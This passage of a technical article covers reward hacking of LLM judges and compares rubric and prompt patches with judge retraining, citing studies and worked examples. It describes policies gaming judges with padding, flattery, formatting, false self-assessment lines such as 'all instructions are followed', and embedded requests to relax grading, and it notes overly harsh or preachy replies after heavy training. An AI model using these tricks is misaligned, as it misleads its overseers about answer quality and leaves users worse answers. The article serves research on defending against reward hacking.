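# Fixing exploited LLM judges: prompt and rubric revisions compared with retraining

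## What is an LLM judge, and which parts of it can be changed?

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another language model. It reads a request and a response and returns a score, or it reads two responses and picks the better one. Developers use judges for work that no simple program can check, such as a cover letter or an explanation of a diagnosis.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wanted a cheap substitute for human raters who compare chatbots, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

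That study used the judge only for measurement. Developers have since begun using judges in training, where the scores determine how the model changes. A model trained on a judge's scores learns whatever raises them, which often means better answers but can also mean longer answers, compliments to the user, or a closing line that praises the response. When the score rises but quality stays the same or falls, researchers call it reward hacking. A developer who notices it can rewrite the judge's instructions or retrain the judge, and these fixes change different parts of the system.

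### From verdict to update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a typical set-up in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in a separate run, on about 20,000 scientific ones. Each prompt had its own rubric, a list of 7.5 criteria on average, which a stronger model had written using a reference answer. The model in training (the policy) wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, assessed each response against the rubric, and its assessment was converted to a score between 0 and 1. If the judge gives a separate verdict for every criterion, it gives about 120 verdicts per prompt. The training algorithm then adjusted the policy's weights slightly to make responses like the high scorers more probable and responses like the low scorers less so, and the updated policy continued to the next prompts.

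The number at the end is a proxy reward: it stands in for a quality that the developer cares about and cannot measure directly. In symbols, the judge computes

$$J_\phi(x, y, R)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $R$ the text of the rubric, and $\phi$ the judge's weights, the numerical parameters that its own training produced. The policy supplies $y$, and the task supplies $x$. That leaves the developer two things to change.

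$R$ is ordinary text, taken here to include the criteria, their importance and the instructions for applying them. An edit to any of these is a text patch, and it takes effect the next time the judge runs. Changing the weights $\phi$ means retraining, which requires examples of right and wrong judgements and time on the hardware. Retraining also affects more than a patch does, because the judge uses the same weights for every rubric, including those that caused no problems.

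$\phi$ usually stays fixed while the policy trains. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), for instance, includes a baseline in which a frozen copy of the starting model judges the policy trained from it. Developers can also add reward terms that don't come from the judge. The reward in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) combines the judge's ranking with separate terms for consistent script, repetition and length of reasoning. Such terms change the final reward without changing $R$ or $\phi$.

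### What the rubric adds up to

Many rubric rewards are additive. For each criterion $k$ the judge decides whether the response meets it ($z_k = 1$) or not ($z_k = 0$). Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight on offer:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

This version comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The maximum in the denominator excludes the negative weights that some rubrics use to penalize faults, so a flawless response scores exactly 1.

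A sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues scores answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The full calculated dose is 780 units, but it is safer to start with about 150. Applying the right formula and recommending the safe dose earn 5 points each, and explaining why only a partial correction is wise earns 4. Showing the calculation and using the patient's weight and blood values earn 3 each, and interpreting his base deficit (a measure of the acidosis) earns 2. A response loses 1 point if it doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection. The positive points add up to 22.

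Suppose a terse answer gives the formula, the safe dose, the reason for that dose and the risk. It scores 14/22, or 0.64. A second answer gives the same advice but also lists the patient's values and comments on his base deficit, and it scores 19/22, or 0.86. If the second answer also ends by falsely claiming to have shown every step of the calculation, and the judge believes this, its score rises to 1. A doctor would give the same dose after reading any of these answers. The first gain came from the rubric, because its criteria award points for the added details, while the second came from the judge misapplying a sound criterion.

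As an alternative to the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric at once and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This trained stronger policies overall, with scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, up to 31% higher in relative terms than those from a judge with no rubric. They found fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret. This helps when looking for an exploit because the weighted sum, unlike a single rating, shows which criterion raised the score.

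### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts. They needed the split for CHERRL, a test environment in which they plant known biases in a judge:

$$J_\phi(x,y,R) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The first term is the quality that the developer wants. The bias term $B$ represents the points that the judge systematically gives for features that do not improve the answer, such as length or a confident tone. The last term is random noise in the verdict. In this notation, $B$ depends on the response and not on the prompt. This is a simplification, but a reasonable one for these tricks, because a sentence of self-praise can be added to any answer.

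Noise is easier to reduce than $B$. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge votes eight times on each debate between two players, and the reward is the average vote, so a winner with six votes gets 0.75. Averaging partly cancels random errors, but it does not reduce $B$. If a judge favours long answers, all eight votes are skewed towards them.

On this account, reward hacking is a stretch of training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls. Nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$, so researchers use a reference judgement, a stronger or independent assessment that plays no part in the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, grading the same responses with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores diverge from the stronger judge's,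 the policy is probably gaming the training judge, but this isn't certain because the stronger judge is also a language model with faults of its own.

### Why training finds the cheap points

Whether training raises $r_{\text{true}}$ or $B$ depends on how the update uses the scores. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO takes a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The advantage therefore depends on how a score compares with the rest of the group, not on how high it is in absolute terms. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the basic version, every word of a response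 shares the same advantage, so a useless sentence in a good answer becomes more likely too. A separate penalty helps keep the policy close to a reference model.

Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a slight bias is enough to steer the update wherever responses tie on quality. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but seven score 0.60 and the eighth, which ends by praising itself, scores 0.61. The eighth gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. The advantages would be the same if the self-praise had added 0.10 instead of 0.01, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the bonus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that low variation within a group inflates the advantages in general.

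$B$ can be easier for the policy to raise than $r_{\text{true}}$. Raising $r_{\text{true}}$ may require medical knowledge that the policy lacks, and no update can reinforce a correct dose that none of the 16 responses contains. The policy may be able to raise $B$ with one sentence that it can already write. That sentence appears by chance in a few samples, earns a small bonus, and appears slightly more often in the next round. The algorithm receives only the sum of $r_{\text{true}}$ and $B$, so it cannot favor points from $r_{\text{true}}$ over points from $B$.

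DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind GRPO, limited the use of preference scores when it trained its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes using fixed rules to reward mathematics and code, and reward models for general requests. Reward models are closely related to LLM judges and output a preference score. DeepSeek used these scores in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps might lead to reward hacking. This limits the damage from a biased reward model but doesn't correct the bias.

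### Four exploits

In every example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. A good answer is to blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water with a stain remover, and wash it as usual.

In the length exploit, the response gives those steps, repeats them in other words, adds general advice on laundry and finishes with a summary. Zheng and colleagues call a judge's preference for longer answers verbosity bias. They tested it on 23 answers containing a numbered list by putting a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the exploit still occurs. One policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) wrote four times as much after training as before.

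Flattery is praise aimed at the user, such as "What a sharp question! You clearly know your fabrics, and scrubbing it hard was an excellent idea." This praise adds no information about the stain, and it endorses a mistake, since hard scrubbing can spread the wine. A judge with a bias toward flattery gives credit for warmth or agreement as if it were help.

Self-assessment is when a response includes claims about its own quality, such as "This answer fully meets the request and covers every step accurately." A judge that treats the claim as evidence will mark criteria as met when they weren't. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier reports of verbose self-evaluations that fooled rubric judges. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found a policy that got high scores by making such claims. At one checkpoint, all eight responses received full rubric credit in 41.2% of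 groups. When every score in a group is equal, every advantage is zero, so the rubric provided no training signal on those prompts.

The format exploit keeps almost all the wording but changes the formatting. The three steps now appear under the headings "Overview", "Step-by-Step Guide" and "Key Takeaways", with half the nouns in bold.

None of these features is a fault in itself. Hard questions need long answers, and a procedure is often clearer as a list. A feature becomes an exploit when it raises the score without improving the answer, so a blanket rule against long or well-organised responses would penalise some good ones.

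### One response or two, one test or many thousands

A pointwise judge reads one response at a time. The baseline judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* is a simple example, in which a "Yes" earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A pairwise judge compares two responses and picks one. Zheng and colleagues note that single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes, while the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Pairwise judges also have position bias, meaning that the order of the responses affects the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases.

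*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* avoids much of this by arranging 16 responses in a ring and comparing only neighbours. That takes 16 judge calls instead of 120, and each response appears once in each position. Because the judge must always choose, no group ends in a complete tie. But when two answers are equally good, the judge may end up choosing by length or layout, since those may be the only differences between them.

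The larger distinction is whether the judge is used to measure a finished model or to train one. In a one-off evaluation, the responses are written before the judge sees them and usually haven't been tailored to it, so an error on a rare kind of response does little harm. In training, a single pass over 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each gives the judge 320,000 responses to evaluate, and the later ones come from a policy shaped by its earlier verdicts. If the judge wrongly accepts a trick that appears once in a thousand responses, the updates will make the trick more common. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work in which policies learned to exploit the false accepts of judges that had no reference answer.

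Accuracy on a fixed set of responses therefore does not reliably predict how useful a judge will be in training. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that answered true or false on each criterion with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings lowered accuracy in all four settings tested. Yet policies trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because finer scores produced fewer ties for GRPO. Several of the gains were smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so the advantage of ratings is modest at best. The mismatch still matters when repairing a judge, because a patch or retraining can improve its accuracy on stored responses without establishing what a policy will learn from it.

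## What does a prompt or rubric patch consist of?

Developers have five main ways to patch a judge's prompt or rubric. They can warn the judge about a bias, add a criterion that penalizes the exploiting behaviour, or add a veto that cancels all other credit. They can also make the judge reason or quote evidence before it scores, or change how the criteria combine into one number. The combination rule is often in the scoring code rather than the prompt, but changing it is just as quick and needs no training data.

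Some rubric edits raise the standard instead of repairing the rubric. *AMARIS* (2026), a system that uses a language model to help improve rubrics, calls this kind of edit an "Upgrade" and reserves "Patch" for edits that fix errors or reward hacking.

### One rubric, five repairs

Take the wine stain again, and suppose a developer uses this invented rubric, worth 10 points:

1. Tells the user to blot the stain (3 points).
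2. Tells the user to soak the shirt in cold water with a stain remover (3 points).
3. Covers every step needed to get the stain out (4 points).

The judge's only instruction is to answer true or false for each criterion. A short answer reads, "Blot the stain with a clean cloth, then wash the shirt. This answer is accurate and covers every step." It leaves out the soak, so it deserves 3 points, or 0.3. The judge takes the closing sentence as evidence for criterion 3 and gives the answer 7 points, or 0.7. A full answer that includes the soak gets 1.0 with or without that closing sentence.

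The table shows the score of each answer, with the self-praise left in, under each of five alternative patches. It assumes that the warning and the quotation rule work as intended. Under the other three patches, the claim still misleads the judge on criterion 3.

| Patch | Text added to the original | Short answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Warning | "Give no credit for claims about the answer's own quality. Credit only the advice." | 0.3 | 1.0 |
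| Penalizing criterion | "4. The answer praises itself (−2 points)." | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Veto | "If the answer praises itself, the total score is 0." | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence before verdict | "Quote the advice that meets the criterion, then answer. If there is none, answer false." | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Combination rule | "Criterion 3 counts only if criteria 1 and 2 are met." | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The penalty in this example is too small. Self-praise earns the short answer 4 points and the penalty removes only 2, so the answer scores higher with the boast (0.5) than without it (0.3), and training would keep reinforcing the boast. A 5-point penalty would reverse that, but it would also cut the full answer's score to 0.5 because of one boastful sentence.

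A veto removes the incentive to boast, however much false credit the boast would earn, but a good answer with a boast then scores no more than an empty one. That may be tolerable in GRPO, where the policy can learn from other responses in the group that give the same advice without the boast. It is worse when the veto is wrongly applied. A cover letter, for example, has to praise the applicant, and an inaccurate judge could mistake this for the response praising itself.

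The warning and the quotation rule give both answers the right score, but they rely on the judge to tell a claim from the advice, which it originally failed to do. The combination rule works even if the judge still makes that mistake, but only because the missing soak has its own criterion. If the developer had forgotten criterion 2, the rule would not have helped.

### Warnings and their exemptions

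Real warnings are much longer than the one in the table, largely because developers also have to list what the judge should leave alone. The researchers behind *OPD Before RL* wrote one for GPT-4o-mini after their policy learned to claim that it had met the rubric. It names five behaviours:

- addressing the grader
- vouching for the answer's own quality
- listing content that the answer should include without supplying it
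- repeating a criterion's keywords without the substance
- padding

The same prompt tells the judge not to penalize headings, summaries, wordy organization, ordinary mistakes or weak prose, and not to give a blanket zero to a response that mixes real content with shortcuts. The judge withdraws credit for a criterion only if the shortcut was its only support, so a complete answer that also contains a boast would keep its points.

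A warning can also cover instructions to the judge within the text it grades. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge, GLM-5.2, grades mathematical proofs written by the policy. The developers instruct it to ignore any passage meant to relax the grading standard, such as a request to assume that missing details are standard. This warning also has an exemption: the judge must not mark a proof down merely for using different lemmas or a different order of steps.

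### Penalties are scarce

Many rubrics give a judge little reason to take points away. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted the criteria in several rubric collections and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that forbid something or require the judge to check that a statement is true. Training greatly raised the policy's success on the first group, while success on the second stayed flat or fell.

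Rubrics sometimes include penalties. Gunjal and colleagues had a model sort its criteria into Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall, where Pitfall covers common mistakes and omissions. These pitfalls are specific to each question, such as forgetting the risk of overcorrection in the sodium bicarbonate example. Self-praise, however, can appear in an answer to any question, so every rubric needs a penalty for it.

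The effect of such a penalty depends on how the scores for each criterion are combined. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, giving a reward of 1 if a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, failing any added criterion reduces the reward to 0. A response that failed only the self-praise criterion out of nine would therefore get 0, whereas it would get 8/9 if the reward were the share of criteria met.

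He et al. compared the two rules. The policy trained with all-or-nothing rewards met the full rubric on 58.1% of test prompts, averaged over three categories, against 53.6% for the policy rewarded for the share of criteria it met. This is weak evidence that strictness prevents hacking, partly because the test counted only perfect responses, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. The policy trained with share-based rewards also did better on conversations with instructions carried over from earlier turns, by 64.4% to 56.4%.

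### Reasoning before the verdict

A language model writes its output in order, so written reasoning can affect a verdict only if it comes before it. The judge that supplied the rewards in *OPD Before RL*, Qwen3-32B, returned a list of true and false values with no explanation. To find out how much credit rested on unsupported claims, the researchers gave the same judge a new prompt that told it to ignore claims of compliance and quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

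The researchers applied this to the 3,082 responses, out of 4,096, that a keyword search had flagged. The average score of all 4,096 fell from 0.830 to 0.422 with the new prompt, and to 0.404 after the check on quotations. Most of the drop came from the prompt, but it introduced the warning and the demand for quotations together, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered the scores. They used the new prompt only to regrade existing responses and did not train a policy against it.

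Reasoning can also make a judge more accurate but its scores less useful for training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model choose the less harmful of two responses and used its probability for each choice as a training label. In a test on 438 pairs, step-by-step reasoning made larger models noticeably more accurate. But the reasoning usually ended by committing to one response, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when the choice was close. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. They behaved better when the researchers forced every probability into the range from 40% to 60%, which preserved the judge's choice but removed most of its confidence.

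### Changing how the points combine

When a rubric's score is a plain weighted sum, a policy can make up for failing a hard criterion with easy points elsewhere. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same number of points as a reminder to stay hydrated, which is very easy for the policy to produce.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, list several alternatives to the sum. Besides vetoes, they use saturation, where gains on one criterion beyond a threshold count for less and less, and interaction terms, where the value of one criterion depends on another. The rule for criterion 3 in the wine example is a simple interaction. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines criteria in a hierarchy and handles critical violations, such as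 repetitive text or the wrong language, separately. It also shows the judge only the material each criterion requires, which gives a policy less text with which to influence the judge.

A judge that is run several times also needs a rule for combining its verdicts. The proof judge in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* reviews each proof eight times and passes it only if no review reports an error. If each review independently has a 50% chance of missing a flaw, all eight will miss it only 1 time in 256. But this rule also rejects more correct proofs, because a judge that wrongly objects to 5% of them in a single review would reject about a third over eight independent reviews. Neither this rule nor averaging votes stops a trick that fools the judge every time.

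### What happened after developers patched their judges

Developers usually write a patch after seeing an exploit, although *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before training starts. To know whether a patch worked, one would want two training runs that differ only in the patch, with a count of how often the exploit occurs in each. None of the four cases below provides both the matched runs and the counts.

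**Constitutional AI.** In the earliest case, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 16 principles for choosing the less harmful of two responses, and the judge applied one, drawn at random, to each pair. With too much training, the policy could become overly harsh in its replies to harmful requests. It could also add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its replies to most prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

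The researchers rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from such responses. One revised principle included an instruction to avoid choices that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Three of the 16 published principles contain a warning of this kind, so if each principle was equally likely to be drawn, the judge saw one for fewer than one pair in five. The researchers thought behaviour improved, but they reported no measurement and no matched run with the old principles. They also describe other changes that seemed to help, including the limits on probabilities, so it is harder to attribute any improvement to the new wording.

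This patch was slower than most because the judge's choices trained a separate preference model, which then supplied the policy's reward. A new principle could affect the policy only after the judge had relabelled the 182,831 pairs and the preference model had learned from the new labels.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. During training, the model used several rubrics to compare pairs of its own responses to open-ended requests. Two of the rules were meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening a response with a compliment to the user or the question. The other forbids any sentence that explains why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request, though a response may still describe what it contains.

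Moonshot has not published the rate of either behaviour before or after it added the rules, or results from a run without them. The judge's weights also changed during training, as it learned from tasks with checkable answers, so even a measured improvement could have come from either the rules or the weight changes.

Moonshot says that, as a side effect, its rubrics may favour confident, assertive responses to questions that have no clear answer. It explains that the anti-hacking rules also prohibit hedges and disclaimers, which the judge often penalizes as uninformative or performative, and that another part of the rubric rewards a single definite answer. The published wording of the two anti-hacking rules does not mention hedging, but a judge can easily treat it as forbidden, because "this may not be accurate" is a comment by the response on itself, just as "this is accurate" is. A patch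 against boasting may therefore have discouraged honest doubt, though Moonshot does not report how often.

In "Rubric Anchors", Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, mainly on writing and emotional conversation. In the early stages, the model quickly learned to exploit particular rubric criteria. They collected responses with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into recurring patterns, and wrote a defence rubric that they applied in all later stages.

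The defence gives a response a score of zero, whatever its other merits, if it contains either of two narrowly defined kinds of praise. A model first isolates the response's opening sentence and checks whether it praises the user's question. "This is a great question" counts, while "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the subject. The model then searches the whole text for praise of the response itself, including praise in a closing note or in bold.

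Precise definitions reduce false alarms but leave gaps. The flattering reply about the wine stain would fail the check for opening praise because it begins with "What a sharp question!" Without that sentence, it would begin with "You clearly know your fabrics" and pass, because this praises the user rather than the question.

Huang and colleagues report that the defence prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, which let them train for longer. They give no figures for this and report no comparison run without the defence. The later stages also used different tasks and rubrics, which could have steadied training. The finished model gained an average of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks, but that gain came from the whole training method, not the defence alone.

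AdvancedIF (He et al.) comes closest to a controlled test. In early experiments, the policy added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave it undeserved credit. He et al. added two questions to every rubric. The first asks whether the response is clean, without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation". The second asks whether the response is complete, with its last sentence not cut off, which probably helps against responses that run on until they hit the length limit.

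The researchers then trained a policy without these two criteria and compared its responses with those of the patched run. They print one pair of responses to a teacher who wants number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the criteria gives five jokes and stops. The one trained without them adds a note after most jokes on which requirements the joke meets, states that the whole set complies, and then repeats the set several times with small revisions.

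The researchers removed the criteria and saw the behaviour return, which is better evidence of cause than the other three cases offer. It still doesn't fully support their conclusion that the criteria "fully address" the problem. They don't report how often either policy praised itself, and they removed both criteria at once, so the effect of each is unknown. The wording is also ambiguous, since a judge could decide that a single line of self-praise is not "very verbose". He and colleagues had also fine-tuned their judge, so the comparison does not show how well the two criteria would work with a judge that hadn't been fine-tuned.

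## How much bias do instructions remove when the responses are fixed?

The simplest way to test a patch is to run the judge with and without it on the same stored responses. Since the responses stay fixed, any change in the verdicts comes from the patch or from random variation between runs. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges this way: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. None is a current model, so the size of each bias matters less here than how much the judges differ.

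### Five judges with different biases

For each bias, Soumik built pairs of answers that deserve a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer with the suspect feature, minus the share in which it picks the other answer. A judge that always picks the answer with the feature scores +1, one with no overall preference scores 0, and one that picks the other answer more often scores below 0.

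Style bias was by far the largest. Each pair presented the same content in Markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and in plain prose. The style bias was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias never exceeded 0.04 on pairs of identical answers.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while on the same pairs GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. Two people are too few to settle what readers prefer, but readability alone can hardly explain a rate of 97%. Readability may explain part of the gap, because the bias was generally strongest on technical and factual questions and weakest in creative writing.

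To measure verbosity bias, Soumik paired 50 answers averaging 64 words with versions that ran to about 178 words without adding facts. Llama (+0.44), Pro (+0.40) and Flash (+0.24) favored the longer versions, while GPT-4o (−0.04) and Claude (−0.12) chose the shorter ones slightly more often. Claude picked the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance, but it clearly did not share Llama's preference for padding.

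Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that tended to reject padded answers could identify useful detail.

### Gains in agreement, and where the strategies did harm

Soumik's main comparison covers four strategies. In the position swap, the judge runs twice with the answers in opposite order, and differing verdicts count as a tie. In the rubric strategy, the judge scores five criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, alongside its verdict. In the reasoning strategy, the judge must analyze the answers step by step before giving a verdict. The combined strategy puts the rubric and reasoning instructions in one prompt and adds the swap. Soumik also tried repeated votes by one judge, votes by judges from different companies, a reference answer and a fuller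 combination, but left them out of the main comparison.

The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human preferences. Figures are percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Judge | Minimal prompt | Position swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 (61–70) | 66.7 (62–72) | 66.0 (61–70) | 66.2 (62–71) | 65.5 (61–70) |
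| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 (53–63) | 58.8 (54–64) | 60.0 (55–65) | 65.2 (61–70) | 69.5 (65–74) |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 (61–70) | 66.5 (62–71) | 64.0 (59–69) | 65.4 (61–70) | 65.7 (61–70) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 (61–70) | 68.0 (63–72) | 67.2 (63–72) | 66.0 (62–71) | 69.5 (65–74) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 (59–68) | 68.2 (64–73) | 65.5 (61–70) | 65.5 (61–70) | 71.0 (67–76) |

The combined strategy raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but barely changed it for GPT-4o and Pro. The rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. Soumik corrected for testing 20 combinations of judge and strategy, since some would look good by luck. After the correction, the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Flash remain significant in both statistical tests, but Claude's gain of about 7 points from reasoning is significant in only one. With 400 items, the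 study could reliably detect only gains of at least 4 or 5 points, so it may have missed smaller ones.

Higher agreement with human labels does not necessarily mean less bias. A verdict counts as correct only if it matches the human label exactly, and people labeled 97 of the 400 comparisons as ties. Flash returned 17 ties with the minimal prompt and 65 with the combined strategy, so part of its gain in agreement probably comes from returning more ties.

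Claude's agreement rose most with the combined strategy, yet its style bias also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone lowered Claude's style bias to 0.49 and Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, which still leaves a strong preference for Markdown. Reasoning and the combined strategy also moved most of the judges towards longer answers. GPT-4o's verbosity score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 with reasoning and +0.28 with the combined strategy, and Llama's rose from +0.44 to +0.46 and +0.56 respectively. No strategy reduced verbosity bias across all five judges.

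Some strategies lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The position swap cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0% and Llama's from 66.5% to 60.0%. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so when the swap turned a disagreement into a tie, the result was wrong even if one of the two verdicts had been right. The rubric cut Llama's accuracy to 58.5%, and the combined strategy cut it to 53.5%. Reasoning didn't lower any judge's accuracy, and it raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%.

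A developer who chose the combined strategy for Llama because of its MT-Bench result would therefore have lost 13 points on answers designed to look better than they are, which is the kind of answer that reward-hacking policies tend to produce.

### Why "penalize length" can overcorrect

None of Soumik's four main strategies tells the judge which bias to watch for, unlike the warnings in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026). Still, the verbosity scores show why a blanket instruction to penalize length would be risky.

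Suppose the instruction lowers every judge's verbosity score by 0.3. Llama's score falls from +0.44 to +0.14, which is an improvement. Claude's falls from −0.12 to −0.42, which leaves it with a bias towards short answers almost as strong as Llama's original bias towards long ones. A policy trained on Claude's verdicts could then raise its reward by leaving out useful content, such as the cold-water soak in the wine-stain answer.

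An instruction aimed at the fault itself, such as "give no credit for repeating a point", is safer because it has little effect on a judge that already discounts repetition. Developers still need to test it on both padded and truncated answers. With the combined strategy, for example, Gemini Pro's verbosity score fell from +0.40 to +0.32, but the number of truncation pairs in which it picked the complete answer also fell, from all 25 to 22. A difference of three pairs is too small to establish a trade-off, but a test with only padded answers would not have revealed a possible one.

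### Stricter verdicts at the same accuracy

A prompt can change which mistakes a judge makes without changing how many it makes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent reasoning models 600 answers to very hard questions and asked them to decide whether each matched the correct answer, which they were shown. The prompts ranged from a bare instruction to a long one with principles, a reasoning procedure and several examples.

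Average accuracy was 96.5% and barely depended on the prompt, but false accepts made up 81.3% of the errors with the bare prompt and 52.4% with the longest one. At average accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 judgments, so the longest prompt would reduce false accepts from about 17 to 11 and increase false rejections from about 4 to 10.

That exchange is usually worth making in training, because a policy can exploit false accepts. A developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the exchange. The result may not carry over to open-ended work, where the judge has no correct answer to compare with and a confident tone could mislead it more easily. The ten judges also supplied most of the labels used to identify errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the label wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, and labelled the other 47 items by hand.

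The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. Switching models changed the share of false accepts among the errors by up to 56.1 percentage points, compared with 28.9 for the longest prompt.

### Six rounds with a code-quality rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a sustained attempt to improve one judge by rewriting its rubric. The judge rated software repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and its scores were too generous. It gave 4 for robustness to a service with a memory leak that would crash it under heavy use, where a human expert gave 1. It also gave 4 to a library that silently discarded errors. Its output identified the code responsible but mislabeled it as defensive programming.

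Wahi revised the rubric four times, then kept its wording and had the judge write its rationale before its score instead of after. The table gives the number of repositories, out of 54, on which the judge matched the reference score exactly. Mean error is the average distance from the reference score.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Share | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
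| 2 | Tighter definitions against leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score cap for memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score cap for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that better wording could not help any further and that the order of the output made the difference. The counts are too small to support that conclusion. Round 6 matched three more repositories than the original rubric and five more than round 5. With 54 repositories, the 95% interval around round 6's rate of 51.9% runs from about 39% to 65%, which includes the rates from every other round.

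All six rounds used the same repositories, so a paired comparison is fairer, but it is also inconclusive. In the most favourable case, the new order corrected five scores and made none worse. If order made no difference, all five changes would still go the same way 1 time in 16. Round 5 also had the lowest result of the six, so the next round was likely to look better anyway.

The fall in mean error makes a real effect more plausible, but the same caution applies to the four revisions that showed no gain. Their results differ from the original's by at most two repositories, and a test of this size could easily miss a modest improvement.

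Wahi ran each version once and claims no statistical significance. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, explain why repeated runs matter. They model a judge whose verdict reverses at random with probability $q$, and call this flipping noise. If the judge's underlying accuracy on pairs is $p$, the measured accuracy is

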